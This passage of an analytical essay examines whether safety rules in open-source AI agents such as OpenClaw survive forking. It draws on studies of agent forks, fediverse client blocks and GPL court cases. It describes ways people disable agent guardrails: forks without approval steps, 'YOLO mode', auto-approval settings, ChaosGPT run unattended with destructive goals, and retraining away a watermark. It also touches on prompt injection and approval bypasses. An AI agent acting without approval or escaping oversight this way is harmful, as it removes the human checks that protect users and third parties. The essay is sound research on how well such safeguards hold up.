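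Direct tests were less favorable. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 205 attack cases against OpenClaw and five derivatives, including those three, and found substantial security risk in all six.

Developers of hardened versions have as much reason to advertise as developers of stripped ones. SecureClaw's developers describe it as an enterprise-hardened fork of OpenClaw and promise checks before and after the agent acts. *enclawed* (2026) presents a hardening framework and compares it with other programs in a table. OpenClaw gets a "no" in every column, but this was almost guaranteed because the columns are the properties enclawed was designed to have.

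Derivatives appear to tighten constraints mainly for commercial reasons. Businesses want access controls and audit records, and Li and colleagues found that OpenClaw, despite its many stars, had no customers among the Fortune 500. These controls protect the company that runs the agent from intruders and from the agent's mistakes. A derivative could earn a higher rating for them while dropping the line that forbids the model from manipulating people. Growth in security features is therefore weak evidence that rules that protect outsiders survive.

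NVIDIA added controls to OpenClaw without making a competing version of it. Its NemoClaw is a wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside an environment with its own rules. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), a policy file sets which network addresses the agent may contact and which files it may reach. OpenShell, a separate component, intercepts requests to any other address, and the operator can approve more addresses. Those allowed by default include GitHub, Telegram and the services of a few AI companies.

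NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) claims that the agent cannot modify these controls while it runs. This would hold even after a prompt injection, in which hostile text that the agent reads takes over its behavior. NVIDIA is describing its own product, however, and the claim doesn't cover the operator, who can run plain OpenClaw instead. The default policy also presumably leaves some ways for data to get out, since an agent that may post to GitHub or Telegram can post private data there.

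A wrapper also avoids much of the merging that a modified fork requires, because NemoClaw's rules sit outside the code that upstream keeps editing. A constraint in a wrapper will probably survive frequent releases better than one in a fork.

### Forks that left the rules alone

Forks that keep the safety rules unchanged attract little attention. CoderClaw's documentation page on the system prompt reads like OpenClaw's with the name changed, and it lists the same "short guardrail reminder to avoid power-seeking behavior or bypassing oversight." Most likely nobody changed the rule, but the page is only indirect evidence of what the prompt contains, because a forker who replaced the name everywhere could have edited the prompt and forgotten to update the page.

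Qwen Code appears to be a similar case. Alibaba adapted it in 2025 from Google's open-source coding agent, Gemini CLI, mainly to suit its own Qwen models. The prompt kept the original's security rules nearly word for word, including one that the model should explain system-changing commands before running them. Alibaba could have rewritten these rules but had no evident reason to.

A constraint can become less effective over time even if a fork leaves it unchanged. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how fixes spread between popular GitHub projects and their forks. They manually reviewed 153 security-related cases and confirmed 83 in which a vulnerability fixed in one project potentially remained in another project of the same family. Their software had selected the cases as likely missed fixes, so the proportion can't be generalized to all forks. The most widely used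 fork of one Rust library was no longer maintained, and many people kept depending on it without knowing.

Agent forks face the same problem. Public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw by April 2026, and Li and colleagues treat bypasses of the approval system as a separate category. If a fork keeps the approval step but never merges upstream's fixes, an attacker may be able to bypass it, yet a file comparison would still count the constraint as surviving.

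### Switching constraints off without a fork

Many people who want fewer constraints don't need to change the source code. When a command needs approval in OpenClaw, the user can allow it once, allow it always or deny it. Choosing "allow always" adds the command to a list of permitted ones, so it no longer needs approval. An agent's owner can gradually remove much of the approval step this way while still running the same code as upstream.

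ZeroClaw offers a quicker way to disable the guardrails. Its *Security-first, with escape hatches* describes "YOLO mode," a single preset that turns them off, for developers and hobbyists who understand the risk. The maintainers stress that it is not the default and that the logs record its use, which are both advantages over silently deleting the guardrails. Users with this preset have little reason to look for something like YoloClaw, so the number of forks without approval steps will understate the number of people who work without them.

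The Cline family shows that an option can spread from a fork to the original program as well as from a program to its forks. Cline, a coding agent for the VS Code editor, asked users to approve each file change and command. In late 2024 a fork called Roo Cline, later Roo Code, added settings for automatic approval. Cline introduced a fuller set of its own in version 3.0 that December, and Kilo Code, which began as a fork of Roo Code, inherited the feature. The approval code survived in all three programs, but approval became a user preference in each, so counting deletions would miss the main change.

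ChaosGPT, the best-known early case of an agent running without human approval, did not depend on deleting a constraint either. It ran on AutoGPT, which was released in March 2023 and was the first agent program to become widely popular. AutoGPT normally paused for the user's approval between steps, but its "continuous mode" skipped the pauses. In April 2023 somebody used this mode to run ChaosGPT with goals that included destroying humanity. The goals were ordinary user input and continuous mode was a standard option with a warning attached, though press accounts often called ChaosGPT a modified version of AutoGPT. ChaosGPT searched the web for information on nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. It failed because the models of the time were weak, so its failure is little evidence of what a similar attempt would achieve now.

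### The missing denominator

These cases don't show what share of forks keep a particular rule. A search for unusual forks will find YoloClaw and free-code because they advertise what they removed, and SecureClaw because it advertises what it added. A fork like CoderClaw turns up only if someone compares its text with OpenClaw's. Forks at the extremes are therefore easier to find than those in between, though how much easier is unknown.

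There appears to be no census of what forks of agent programs did with their constraints. According to *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), formal academic literature on OpenClaw and similar programs is still limited, so the paper draws on public repositories, documentation and a small number of early analyses. Two larger studies of forks, one of GitHub in general and one of agent skills, suggest what a census might find.

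Zhu and colleagues collected 5.8 million forks of 2,000 popular GitHub projects, and 2.9 million remained after they removed repositories that weren't software. Of these, 3,820, or about one in 760, had new commits (saved changes) in the past year, at least ten stars and at least 100 commits of their own. At that rate, the 16,578 forks that OpenClaw had on January 30 would yield about 22 independent programs. This estimate is rough because OpenClaw isn't a typical project and has gained many more forks since then, but it suggests that one researcher could read the prompts of all the independent programs.

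Most projects with any active forks had one or two, while one had 207. Only 6.92 percent of the forks' commits appeared in a proposal to another project, although maintainers accepted about 90 percent of the proposals they received. If agent forks behave the same way, an improvement to an approval step in a fork will usually stay in that fork.

The second study comes closer to the question. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, examined forks of six popular collections of skills, the instruction files that tell an agent how to do particular jobs. Of the 67,264 forks they listed, they kept the 6,516 (about one in ten) that had changed more than five minutes after being created. After comparing branches and removing duplicates and irrelevant changes, they had 1,126 cases in which somebody had adapted an existing skill.

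Forkers added a hard constraint, meaning a mandatory or prohibitive rule, in 14.6 percent of these cases and weakened or removed one in 9.2 percent. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for the uneven size of the six collections, the figures were 10.6 and 6.3 percent. This is the only direct count of constraints in forked agent instructions among these studies, and it suggests that forking does not mainly remove rules. More often still, forkers edited a skill's description or added a step to a procedure, which supports the view that most of them are working on something other than the rules.

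The study has several limits as evidence about safety. A hard constraint in a coding skill may be a demand to write tests first, which is unrelated to safety. Wu and colleagues left out forks that deleted whole skills, so deleting an entire safety checklist would not count as relaxing a constraint. One collection supplied 61.6 percent of the cases. A language model assigned the labels, though human checks of a sample found that it was fairly accurate but tended to miss labels. Changes aimed at safety protections in the instructions were rare, at 1.9 percent.

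Wu and colleagues also found that 18.6 percent of the adaptations added security-sensitive content, most often references to files that may hold passwords or keys. Such content can be legitimate, but it can also make a fork riskier even if every original rule remains, and a census of the rules alone would not detect the added risk.

A census of OpenClaw forks could combine the methods of these two studies. The researcher would start from GitHub's list and add copies outside it, like win4r's copy of free-code, by searching public code for a distinctive passage. That passage should come from a part of the program unrelated to the Safety section, because searching for the section's own words would find only the copies that kept it. The researcher would also need to count rewrites separately.

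For each active fork, the researcher would find the last version it shared with upstream and check whether that version already had the rule or a later merge added it. The researcher should record more than whether the rule is present, because in ZeroClaw's history some rules were reworded, limited to certain settings, or replaced by checks in code. The researcher would also need to look at the default settings and read the changes themselves. Wu and colleagues found that commit messages typically describe the result of a change and seldom the need for it.

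Even a random sample of 100 active forks would be informative. If all of them had kept a rule, the true removal rate could be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would be reassuring for a rule meant to prevent accidents. To estimate how many people the rule protects, the researcher would weight each fork by its number of users, using downloads because they are a better guide than stars. Checking whether the rule still works would require running the forks on the same tasks with the same model.

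Even a complete census would cover only public forks and miss private copies, where deliberate misuse is more likely. OpenClaw's license lets anyone change the program without disclosing the changes, and a person who removes a rule in order to harm others has good reason to hide them.

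## Earlier open programs that had values written into them

OpenClaw's oldest forks are about a year old, so they can't show whether a rule lasts for many years. The developers of some older open programs also wrote their values into the code, and people have been forking those programs for longer. The best-documented cases come from the fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Most of its programs are open source, and several of their developers had firm views about who should be allowed to use them.

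### Tusky's block on Gab

Mastodon, the best-known fediverse program, works much like Twitter. People reach their accounts through a browser or a client, a separate app that works with any Mastodon server. In 2019 the social network Gab replaced its own software with a fork of Mastodon. Gab calls itself a free-speech site, but many people consider it a home for hate speech, and Apple and Google had banned its app from their stores. In *Gab switches to Mastodon's code*, Mastodon's founder, Rochko (2019), wrote that the switch was a way around the bans, because Gab's users could now log in through any Mastodon client.

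On June 17, 2019, about two weeks before Gab switched to Mastodon's code, the developers of the Android client Tusky merged a change that blocks logins to Gab. If a user tries to log in to a server at gab.com or gab.io, the app plays the video of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" instead. *Hard-coded censorship in Open Source Mastodon clients* (Naskali, 2020) reports that the proposal drew 167 comments before the developers locked the discussion. Some commenters thought the block might be illegal, while others wanted to keep Gab out but disliked the prank.

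Tusky's draft *FAQ* denies that the block is censorship, arguing in part that people can still reach Gab by other means and can fork Tusky. The developers therefore defended the block partly on the grounds that anyone could remove it.

The repository of TuskyUncensored, a fork without the block, dates from June 20, three days after the merge and before Gab had switched. A second fork, named Gab, followed in April 2020. Its owner, johanw666, describes it in *Gab* as a version of Tusky that "does not censor free-speech nodes." A third fork, Husky, also lacks the block, according to a user in the forum thread *Discouraged by F-Droid Censorship*.

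The license allowed both the block and its removal. Naskali concludes that the GPL lets developers include functions that restrict users, as long as users are free to remove them. Naskali also argues that Tusky remained open source but was no longer free software, because Gab's users could not run the official app for their own purposes. One defender of the block had argued that the app still ran for them but did less. Naskali finds this unconvincing because the same could be said of copy-protection software that starts but then denies access.

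How much the freedom to remove the block was worth in practice was also in dispute. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, said in F-Droid's *Public Statement on Neutrality of Free Software* (2019) that any restriction in free software is "basically ineffective" because people can delete it. Naskali points out that deleting it means changing the code and compiling the app, which most smartphone users can't do. They could install somebody else's unblocked version, but then they had to trust whoever distributed it. TuskyUncensored was on Google Play for a while, until Google removed it. (Naskali thinks that the block itself probably broke Google's rules, which require apps to have basic functionality, yet Google removed the version without the block.)

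F-Droid was right that a version without the block was available within days, but few people seem to have wanted it. Ecosyste.ms recorded 2,540 GitHub stars for Tusky in March 2025, and in 2026 it recorded 14 for TuskyUncensored and six for the Gab fork. Most of Tusky's users presumably had no Gab account and never saw the block, so they had no reason to switch. The figures are poor evidence of what Gab's users did, since those users could use a browser or another client.

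One developer restored the block in *Husky But With The Gab Rickroll Put Back In*, a fork of Husky whose only other substantial difference is its name. The earlier calculation of survival over generations assumed that nobody restores a lost rule, and this fork is a small exception. According to the fork's page, last changed in July 2022, Tusky still had the block, so the rule had lasted about three years in the version with by far the most stars.

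### Clients that lifted the block or never had it

Tusky's developers had copied the idea from another client, Sengi, and others made similar changes. Of the six apps that Mastodon listed on its homepage in July 2019, four blocked Gab in some way, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation* (2019).

Their developers had different reasons. The developer of Amaroq, an iPhone client, wanted to avoid trouble with Apple, whose store policies prohibit unmoderated hateful content. The developer of Mast added a block after users asked for one, and angry Gab users responded with one-star reviews. The developer of Subway Tooter did not expect the stores to punish clients for supporting Gab, since people could also reach Gab through Google's own Chrome browser.

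The free version of Fedilab, an Android client, at first blocked Gab because its developer worried about Google's content policy. The developer asked Google about the risk of a ban, received no reply and lifted the block, explaining that it was not a client developer's role to choose which servers people could use. Anyone who wanted a strong block could ask a server administrator for one. F-Droid respected both Tusky's decision and Fedilab's, though it refused to distribute apps that promoted Gab.

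Fedilab's developer removed the block from the original program because they no longer expected to be punished for leaving it out. A constraint that a developer adds under outside pressure may last only as long as the pressure does, and someone who forks the program may never have faced that pressure.

### Lemmy's slur filter

Lemmy is a fediverse program for discussion forums, similar to Reddit. Early versions filtered a fixed list of slurs out of posts. In a statement defending this, Lemmy's developers said that the filter's existence alone had kept many racists and other bigots from opening an account or running a server. They called this "a clear net positive" and told anyone who wanted to use the words to go elsewhere.

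The developers conceded that the list was made for American English and could block innocent words in other languages, and they offered to fix such errors one at a time. Some users objected that this still left the program centered on English. Others pointed out that groups sometimes reclaim the slurs used against them, or argued that each server in a network of independent servers should set its own rules. One reply to Lemmy's statement asked the developers to move the list into a settings file, because not every administrator could find the right expression in the code and patch it.

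A supporter of Lemmy's filter argued that it drove bigots away even though it was "trivial to remove or modify." If so, a rule that is easy to delete can still be useful, because people learn from it what kind of community to expect. But nobody seems to have measured the effect, and another user replied that nobody knew how Lemmy's culture would have differed under other rules. An agent's safety prompt is less likely to deter people this way, because most of those it might put off will never read it.

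In *Lemmy Release v0.14.0*, dessalines and nutomic (2021) announced on November 17 that they had removed the fixed filter. They considered it unnecessary because Lemmy now had other moderation tools, including ways to report posts and block users. Upgrading removed the filter unless administrators copied some lines into their settings file.

The change in the default probably mattered more than the move from code to settings. Administrators had previously needed to edit the program to remove the filter, but after the release they lost it unless they acted to keep it. The developers' server, lemmy.ml, still has a filter, while some of the largest servers reportedly run without one. Lemmy had only about 20,000 users on 35 servers at the time of the release, so most people who have used it probably never used a version with the fixed list.

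Lemmy's developers loosened their own rule and left the word-filtering code in the program, so the change did not require a fork to displace Lemmy. Cline's developers later did much the same when they turned approval into a user preference.

### A hidden blocklist and the fork that removed it

Lemmy's developers published their list and argued for it, but the developer of Tesseract, a separate web interface for Lemmy, built in a list of blocked servers without telling the people who installed the program. The administrators of one Lemmy server noticed the list and, in 2026, published a fork without it. In the fork's description, *Tesseract*, db0 accuses the original developer of having "silently blacklisted" left-wing and trans-friendly servers.

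db0's account of the motive is one side of a quarrel. Tesseract's wider set of filters reportedly covered conservative topics and a good deal of spam as well. But people on either side had reason to object to the secrecy. Anyone who tried to connect to a blocked server reportedly got a message that the server was incompatible with the program, so even an administrator could mistake a deliberate block for a technical fault.

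Stallman's argument that forks protect users fits this case well. A few people could read the code, and they removed the part they objected to. Everyone who uses their server's copy of the interface benefits without having to understand the code. A license or technical lock that stopped forkers from deleting Tusky's block would also have stopped db0 from deleting this one, because it would protect good and bad values alike.

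The protection is limited, though. The fork had only three stars, and administrators who have never heard of the list have no reason to look for a version without it. Tesseract also reportedly downloads a second, much longer set of filters each time it loads. Developers can change such rules without publishing new code, so people who inspect the repository won't see them. To get rid of them, a forker must find and remove the code that fetches them.

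### Moving the rule into the model

Developers of open image generators have tried to make a rule harder to delete by putting it in the model. If a program instead adds an invisible watermark in a separate step after making an image, a forker can delete that step.

*The Stable Signature* (2023) describes a method of marking generated images that has no separate step to delete. Its developers first train an encoder and an extractor together. The encoder hides a short string of bits in an image *x* by adding a faint pattern δ at strength α, which produces the marked image *x* + αδ. The extractor learns to read the bits back, even after certain changes to the image. The developers then discard the encoder and adjust the decoder, the part of the image generator that produces the final picture, until the extractor finds the same chosen message in every picture the decoder makes. Someone who deletes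 lines from the surrounding program will still get marked images.

But people who can download a model can also retrain it. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) removed the watermark by training the model further, and the images kept their visual quality. With the rule in the model, removing it required someone who could train models, where before it needed only a text editor. That probably deters casual forkers but doesn't help much against determined ones, and once somebody shares a retrained model, others can use it without doing any training.

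### When the original developer quits

Sangwan, the developer of the video face-swapping program Roop, gave up on the whole project. In the description of a sister project, Sangwan had asked users to get consent before using a real person's face and to say that the result is a deepfake when they post it. Users could ignore this request without changing any code.

In mid-2023, another developer with access to roop's code added a video to the project's documentation that the notice in *Roop* calls "problematic." It stayed there for two weeks before anyone alerted the lead developer, who then ended the project because, according to the notice, they lacked the time or interest to oversee software "with such ethical issues."

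Other people kept developing roop. One Ecosyste.ms listing shows it with about 30,500 stars and 6,900 forks. A fork called roop-unleashed had 2,416 stars and was still receiving changes at the end of December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Another derivative, hacksider's *roop-cam*, was a fork of a project named nsfw-roop, which suggests that at least one forker wanted to use it for sexual images.

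When developers withdraw from an open program over ethical concerns, they give up their influence on its later versions. People with fewer scruples may then maintain the most popular fork. A maintainer who worries about misuse can sometimes do more good by staying and keeping strict defaults, though nobody is obliged to keep working on a program they regret.

### Keeping a fork up to date

The Tusky forks show that it can take little work to leave out a small rule for years. TuskyUncensored was still receiving changes in September 2024, more than five years after it began. The fork named Gab had 210 commits in the year before Ecosyste.ms examined it in 2026, and its main branch appears to follow Tusky's version numbers. The same people, including Tusky's most active developer, top the list of contributors to both forks. Each fork evidently took in Tusky's work while leaving out the block,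 as expected, since Git preserves a small deletion through later merges.

Adding a rule back took more effort in one case. The developer who restored the block to Husky started from one version of the program and later switched to another with an unconnected Git history. Git had no common ancestor to work from, so the developer presumably had to add the block to the new version by hand.

Gab, which heavily modified its fork of the Mastodon server, suffered a security breach in early 2021. Rochko says the likely causes were Gab's own changes and its failure to merge important security fixes from Mastodon. He openly opposes Gab, so his assessment is not neutral. If he is right, even a company that had raised millions of dollars from supporters did not keep its fork up to date.

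Gab's trouble is probably not unusual. Zhou and colleagues found that few hard forks merged anything, and Zhu and colleagues found many missed security fixes. The Tusky forks don't contradict those studies. Forks like TuskyUncensored, which exist to undo one decision, have good reason to stay close to upstream, while forks that become programs in their own right tend to drift away. Users are more likely to choose the second kind for its features, and may not think about its missing fixes.

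This matters for any safety rule that the upstream maintainers improve after a fork begins. Suppose OpenClaw's maintainers find that newer models misread the instruction to pause and ask, and they reword it. A fork that regularly merges upstream changes will get the new wording. If its owner has edited the same line, the owner will have to choose between the versions. A fork that never merges will keep the old wording, and a rewrite will get the new wording only if its developers notice the change and copy it.

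If established agent forks merge as rarely as those in Zhou and colleagues' sample, at most about one in six would receive the better rule through a merge. The share could be higher now that coding agents can help with merges. It could also be lower than the share that receives security fixes, because a serious vulnerability usually gets a public advisory that warns maintainers of related programs, while a better-worded safety instruction may get one line in the release notes. Upstream maintainers could help by announcing important changes to safety rules as they do security fixes.

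### Who was restricted, and who was protected

The earlier prediction was that constraints protecting the person who runs a program outlast constraints protecting third parties. The blocks on Gab and Lemmy's filter were mainly meant to protect other people, and in each case somebody removed or loosened the rule. This is consistent with the prediction but hardly tests it, because none of these cases includes a rule that protects the person running the program, such as a warning before deleting data.

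Tusky's block does not fit a simple version of the prediction, because it protected third parties and still lasted for years in the main program. It probably lasted because it restricted almost nobody who wanted to use Tusky. Lemmy's filter caused more trouble for users, since it could block innocent words in posts by people the developers welcomed. A rule's survival may therefore depend less on whom it protects than on how many of the program's own users run into it. If so, OpenClaw's instruction not to seek power would have a good chance of surviving, and a better one than a rule against sending bulk messages.

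Self-interest still explains some of these cases if it includes developers' interests. Amaroq's developer blocked Gab to keep the app in Apple's store, and Fedilab's developer dropped a similar block when the danger seemed to have passed. Both blocks restricted users, but the developers added them to protect their own apps.

These hand-picked cases can't establish how common any of this is. As with the agent forks, the cases that caused arguments are the easiest to find. The cases also aren't independent. Tusky's developers copied their block from Sengi, and Lemmy, Tesseract and the Mastodon clients all belong to the same network, where people follow one another's disputes.

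Researchers could make the comparison proposed earlier using Tusky's own forks, of which Ecosyste.ms counted 389 in March 2025. They could check the forks modified since Tusky added the block for both the block and a feature that protects the user, such as a confirmation before deleting a post. They would have to account for the block's fame and for the at least two people who forked Tusky specifically to remove it.

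## What courts and settlements have made copyleft preserve

Tusky's license, the GPL, allowed anyone to delete the block on Gab, but anyone who distributed an unblocked version had to offer its source under the same license. Developers have enforced that duty in court since 2004, often against much larger companies. No court in the best-known cases made anyone keep a rule about what a program may do.

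### How a license binds someone who never signed it

A forker usually signs nothing and may never speak to the original developers. The license binds them anyway, because copyright law reserves the copying, changing and distribution of a program to its author, and anyone else needs permission. The GPL gives everyone that permission on conditions. Section 9 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License* (2007), the AGPL, contains the reasoning. Nobody has to accept the license to run the program, but nothing else permits them to change it or pass it on, so anyone who does so has accepted the terms. (The foundation is the nonprofit that publishes the GPL family of licenses.)

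A company that distributes a modified AGPL agent and refuses to share the source loses its permission under section 8 of the license. Each further copy then infringes copyright, just as an unauthorized copy of a closed program would. The company gains little by arguing that the license is invalid, because without a license it never had permission. A first-time violator regains its rights permanently if it corrects the violation within 30 days of receiving the copyright holder's notice.

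When a court finds copyright infringement, it usually orders the defendant to stop distributing the program and sometimes awards damages. It doesn't normally order the defendant to publish its source code, so the defendant can either comply with the license or withdraw the product.

None of this applies to private changes, so a person who alters an AGPL agent and is its only user doesn't have to show the changes to anyone.

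### What developers have won

Harald Welte, a developer of the Linux component netfilter, took Sitecom to court in Germany for selling a wireless router that contained netfilter without offering the source or including the license text. In April 2004 a Munich court barred the company's German branch from distributing netfilter unless it complied with the GPL, and in May the court upheld the order. The judges found the GPL's conditions enforceable under German law and added that if the terms were invalid, Sitecom would have had no right to distribute the code.

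The early suits in the United States concerned BusyBox, a collection of small tools found in many routers and televisions. Two of its developers sued Monsoon Multimedia in New York in 2007, and the company settled within six weeks. It agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, notify earlier customers of their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Several other companies settled on similar terms.

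In 2009 one of the two developers and Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that enforces copyleft licenses, sued 14 more companies, including Westinghouse Digital Electronics. In 2010 the judge barred Westinghouse from distributing BusyBox, awarded $90,000 in damages and about $48,000 in legal costs, and ordered the company to hand over its remaining infringing televisions. The ruling is weak precedent because Westinghouse had stopped contesting the case.

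American law was less settled than these results suggest, because breaking a license term isn't always copyright infringement. If the term is only a promise, the author can sue for breach of contract, but damages are hard to calculate for a program the author gives away. If the term is a condition of the permission to copy, the author can sue for infringement and ask the court to stop the copying. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court treated the terms of an open-source license as conditions. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that made free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company had copied the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of the changes. The project used the Artistic License, which is not a copyleft license in the strict sense, but the court's reasoning carries over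 to the GPL. Katzer settled in 2010, agreeing to pay $100,000 and stop copying the program.

Stockfish is a chess engine under the GPL. The German company ChessBase had been selling Fat Fritz 2, which consisted largely of Stockfish with a different neural network. Stockfish's developers declared that ChessBase had forfeited its license, and they sued the company in 2021. Under a settlement reached in November 2022, ChessBase could not distribute any program containing Stockfish for a year and had to appoint a compliance officer for free software. After that year it could sell such programs again if it followed the GPL.

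The largest known award came in France. The cooperative Entr'Ouvert offered Lasso, a library for logging in to several services with one account, under either the GPL or a paid license. The telecom company Orange built Lasso into a platform for a French government website without meeting the GPL's conditions or paying. Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011, and two courts held that it should have sued over a contract rather than copyright. France's highest court overturned that in 2022. In February 2024, 13 years after the suit began, the Paris court of appeal found infringement and awarded damages that included €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral harm. The paid license presumably made the economic loss easier to calculate, an advantage most developers of free programs can't count on.

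Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued VMware, arguing that it had combined parts of Linux with its own closed program and therefore owed users the source of the combination. A Hamburg court dismissed the suit in 2016 because Hellwig had not shown precisely which passages in VMware's product he had written and why copyright protected them. An appeals court agreed in 2019. Neither court decided whether the combination violated the GPL.

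Agent developers could find proof even harder. A program like OpenClaw combines thousands of contributions, increasingly written by coding agents. In 2025 a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to receive copyright. If a developer can't show enough human authorship in a piece of the scaffold, there may be no copyright in that piece to support license conditions.

### Vizio and the buyer's right to sue

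The plaintiffs so far were copyright holders or worked with them. Software Freedom Conservancy is now trying to establish that an ordinary buyer can enforce the GPL. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, found Linux and other copyleft programs on it, and sued in a California court in October 2021. It argues that GPLv2, the version that covers Linux, is a contract between Vizio and the programs' developers. Buyers could then enforce the contract as third-party beneficiaries, because it exists partly for their benefit. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case*, the complaint asks for no money, only for the source code, which courts rarely order defendants to release in copyright suits.

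The claim differs from what copyleft's supporters used to teach. Mitchell (2023), in *We Were Wrong About the GPLs*, reports that the nonprofit's lawyers told the court that guidance published by their client and by the Free Software Foundation had been legally wrong.

So far the rulings are mixed. Vizio argued that copyright law displaced the contract claim, but a federal judge sent the case back to the state court, which refused in December 2023 to end it early. In December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal tentatively ruled that Vizio had a duty to provide the source, but the ruling didn't become final (FOSS Force, 2025). *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (Baker Botts, 2026) explains that she left the dispute for a jury in February 2026 because both the buyer's right to sue and the facts were still in doubt. One disputed fact is whether an employee of the nonprofit accepted an offer of source code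 that appeared in the television's menu.

Judge Leal sided with Vizio on one point, ruling that GPLv2 doesn't require a manufacturer to let buyers install modified software on the device, or to keep the device working if they do. Software Freedom Conservancy responded that people would exaggerate the ruling, and said it would keep demanding the scripts used to install the original software.

According to *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026), the trial was due to begin in January 2026 but was postponed because the court needed the time for an older case. Baker Botts gave August as the new date. Software Freedom Conservancy now says late 2026 and lists the case as ongoing, with no verdict.

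If the nonprofit wins, someone who receives a forked agent under the GPL could demand the source code without waiting for the upstream developers to act. Those developers may not know the fork exists, or may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

### How common violations are

Most violations never reach a court, so the lawsuits don't show how well people comply. Duan, Bijlani and colleagues built a tool that searches an app's compiled code for traces of known open-source programs, such as distinctive strings and function names (*Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*, 2017). They ran it on more than 1.6 million free Android apps and found over 40,000 potential violations of the GPL or AGPL.

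That is about one for every 40 apps. Most apps presumably contain no GPL code, so the rate among those that do must be much higher. But a scan of this kind can't detect whether a developer had bought a separate license, so some of the 40,000 may be false positives.

In 2011 OpenLogic used a better denominator but a much smaller sample. It scanned 635 leading mobile apps, found fewer than 70 with code under the Apache license or the GPL family, and checked whether those apps met basic duties such as including the license text and, for GPL code, offering the source. Only 29 percent did. OpenLogic sold compliance services, so it had an interest in finding low compliance.

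Both measurements are old and neither concerns agents, but they suggest that many people who fork a copyleft agent would neglect even the duties that courts have upheld. Companies with more to lose are probably more careful. In a note on the Vizio case, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) urges organizations to make sure their use of open-source software doesn't oblige them to disclose their own code.

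### What a modified program must keep doing

Most of the GPL's conditions concern what people hand over with a program. A few also restrict how they may change its behavior.

Section 13 of the AGPL requires a modified program that people use over a network to prominently offer them its source, free of charge. Developers usually do this with a link. A forker who deletes the link from a public chatbot and provides no other offer breaks the license by changing what the program does.

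If someone forks an AGPL agent, removes its approval steps and lets the public talk to it on Telegram, those people are entitled to the modified source because they are using the agent over a network. They can then find the deletion in the source. A stranger who only receives an unwanted email from the agent probably does not count as a user, though no court seems to have decided the point. The duty to offer source also applies only to people who modify the program. An owner who edits a workspace file such as SOUL.md has arguably changed their own data and not the program, and so may not have to disclose the edit.

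GPLv3 and the AGPL have a similar rule about legal notices in section 5(d). A program with an interactive interface must display a copyright notice, a statement that there is no warranty, and a way to read the license. A forker can't remove these displays, but doesn't have to add them if the original had none. GPLv2 has an older version of the rule for programs that print an announcement when they start.

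The license therefore protects some behavior against forkers, but only behavior that tells users about their rights. It does not protect limits on what the program can do to users or anyone else.

### Terms that protect removal

Other parts of the license make constraints easier to remove. Many countries forbid people to break technical locks on copyrighted works. Under Section 3 of GPLv3 and the AGPL, anyone who distributes the program gives up the legal power to forbid users to break such locks while exercising their rights under the license. A developer may add a check that stops the agent if anyone has altered its safety module, but a forker may delete both the check and the module.

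Under section 6, a company that sells a consumer device with GPLv3 software in it must usually also supply whatever information a buyer needs to install a modified version. The maker of a household robot that runs an AGPL agent might therefore have to help owners install a version without the safety rules. The maker could deny a modified robot access to its network only if the modification harmed the network or broke the network's communication rules.

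Section 7 deals with extra terms that authors attach to the license. It lists six kinds that an author may add:

- different disclaimers of warranty or limits on liability
- a duty to preserve reasonable legal notices or author attributions
- a ban on misrepresenting the program's origin, or a duty to mark modified versions as different
- limits on using the authors' names for publicity
- a refusal to license trademarks
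- a duty to cover the authors' costs if a distributor's own promises to customers make the authors liable

Any other added term that restricts people is a "further restriction," and a recipient "may remove that term."

*AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (Kühn, 2026) explains the trick that this sentence was meant to stop. A company would put GPLv2 in one file of its program and, in another, a notice that the program was under GPLv2 but couldn't be used commercially. GPLv2 already barred people who received the program and passed it on from imposing further restrictions, but it didn't bind a company that owned the whole program. Users therefore had to follow the strictest interpretation.

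### Neo4j and the limits of the removal clause

A dispute over the Neo4j database tested whether the removal clause works against the original owner. Neo4j's makers had offered their enterprise edition under both the AGPL and a paid license. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), they released version 3.4 in May 2018 under the AGPL's terms plus the Commons Clause, which barred people who hadn't paid from reselling the program or selling certain support services. From that November, they offered new versions only under a paid license.

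John Mark Suhy, who ran the consulting company PureThink, had been a partner of Neo4j. He and others took the version with the Commons Clause, removed the clause and promoted the result, ONgDB, as a free and open-source version of the enterprise edition. Neo4j sued, mainly over trademarks and false advertising. The false advertising claim depended partly on whether the defendants had been entitled to remove the clause.

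The trial court sided with Neo4j. In the reasoning quoted by Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, the AGPL addresses the licensee as "you," so its ban on further restrictions applies to people who receive the program. The court said that sections 7 and 10 "do not prohibit a licensor" from adding restrictions, and that an owner may license its work on whatever terms it likes.

This answers a slightly different question from the one the defendants raised. An owner may well be free to add a restriction that a recipient is then free to remove, and the removal clause is addressed to the recipient. The nonprofit Software Freedom Conservancy argued in its appeal brief that section 7 gives recipients an absolute right that section 10 doesn't limit. It added that Neo4j had chosen to adopt the whole text of the AGPL, and that the court should not rescue the company from a poor choice.

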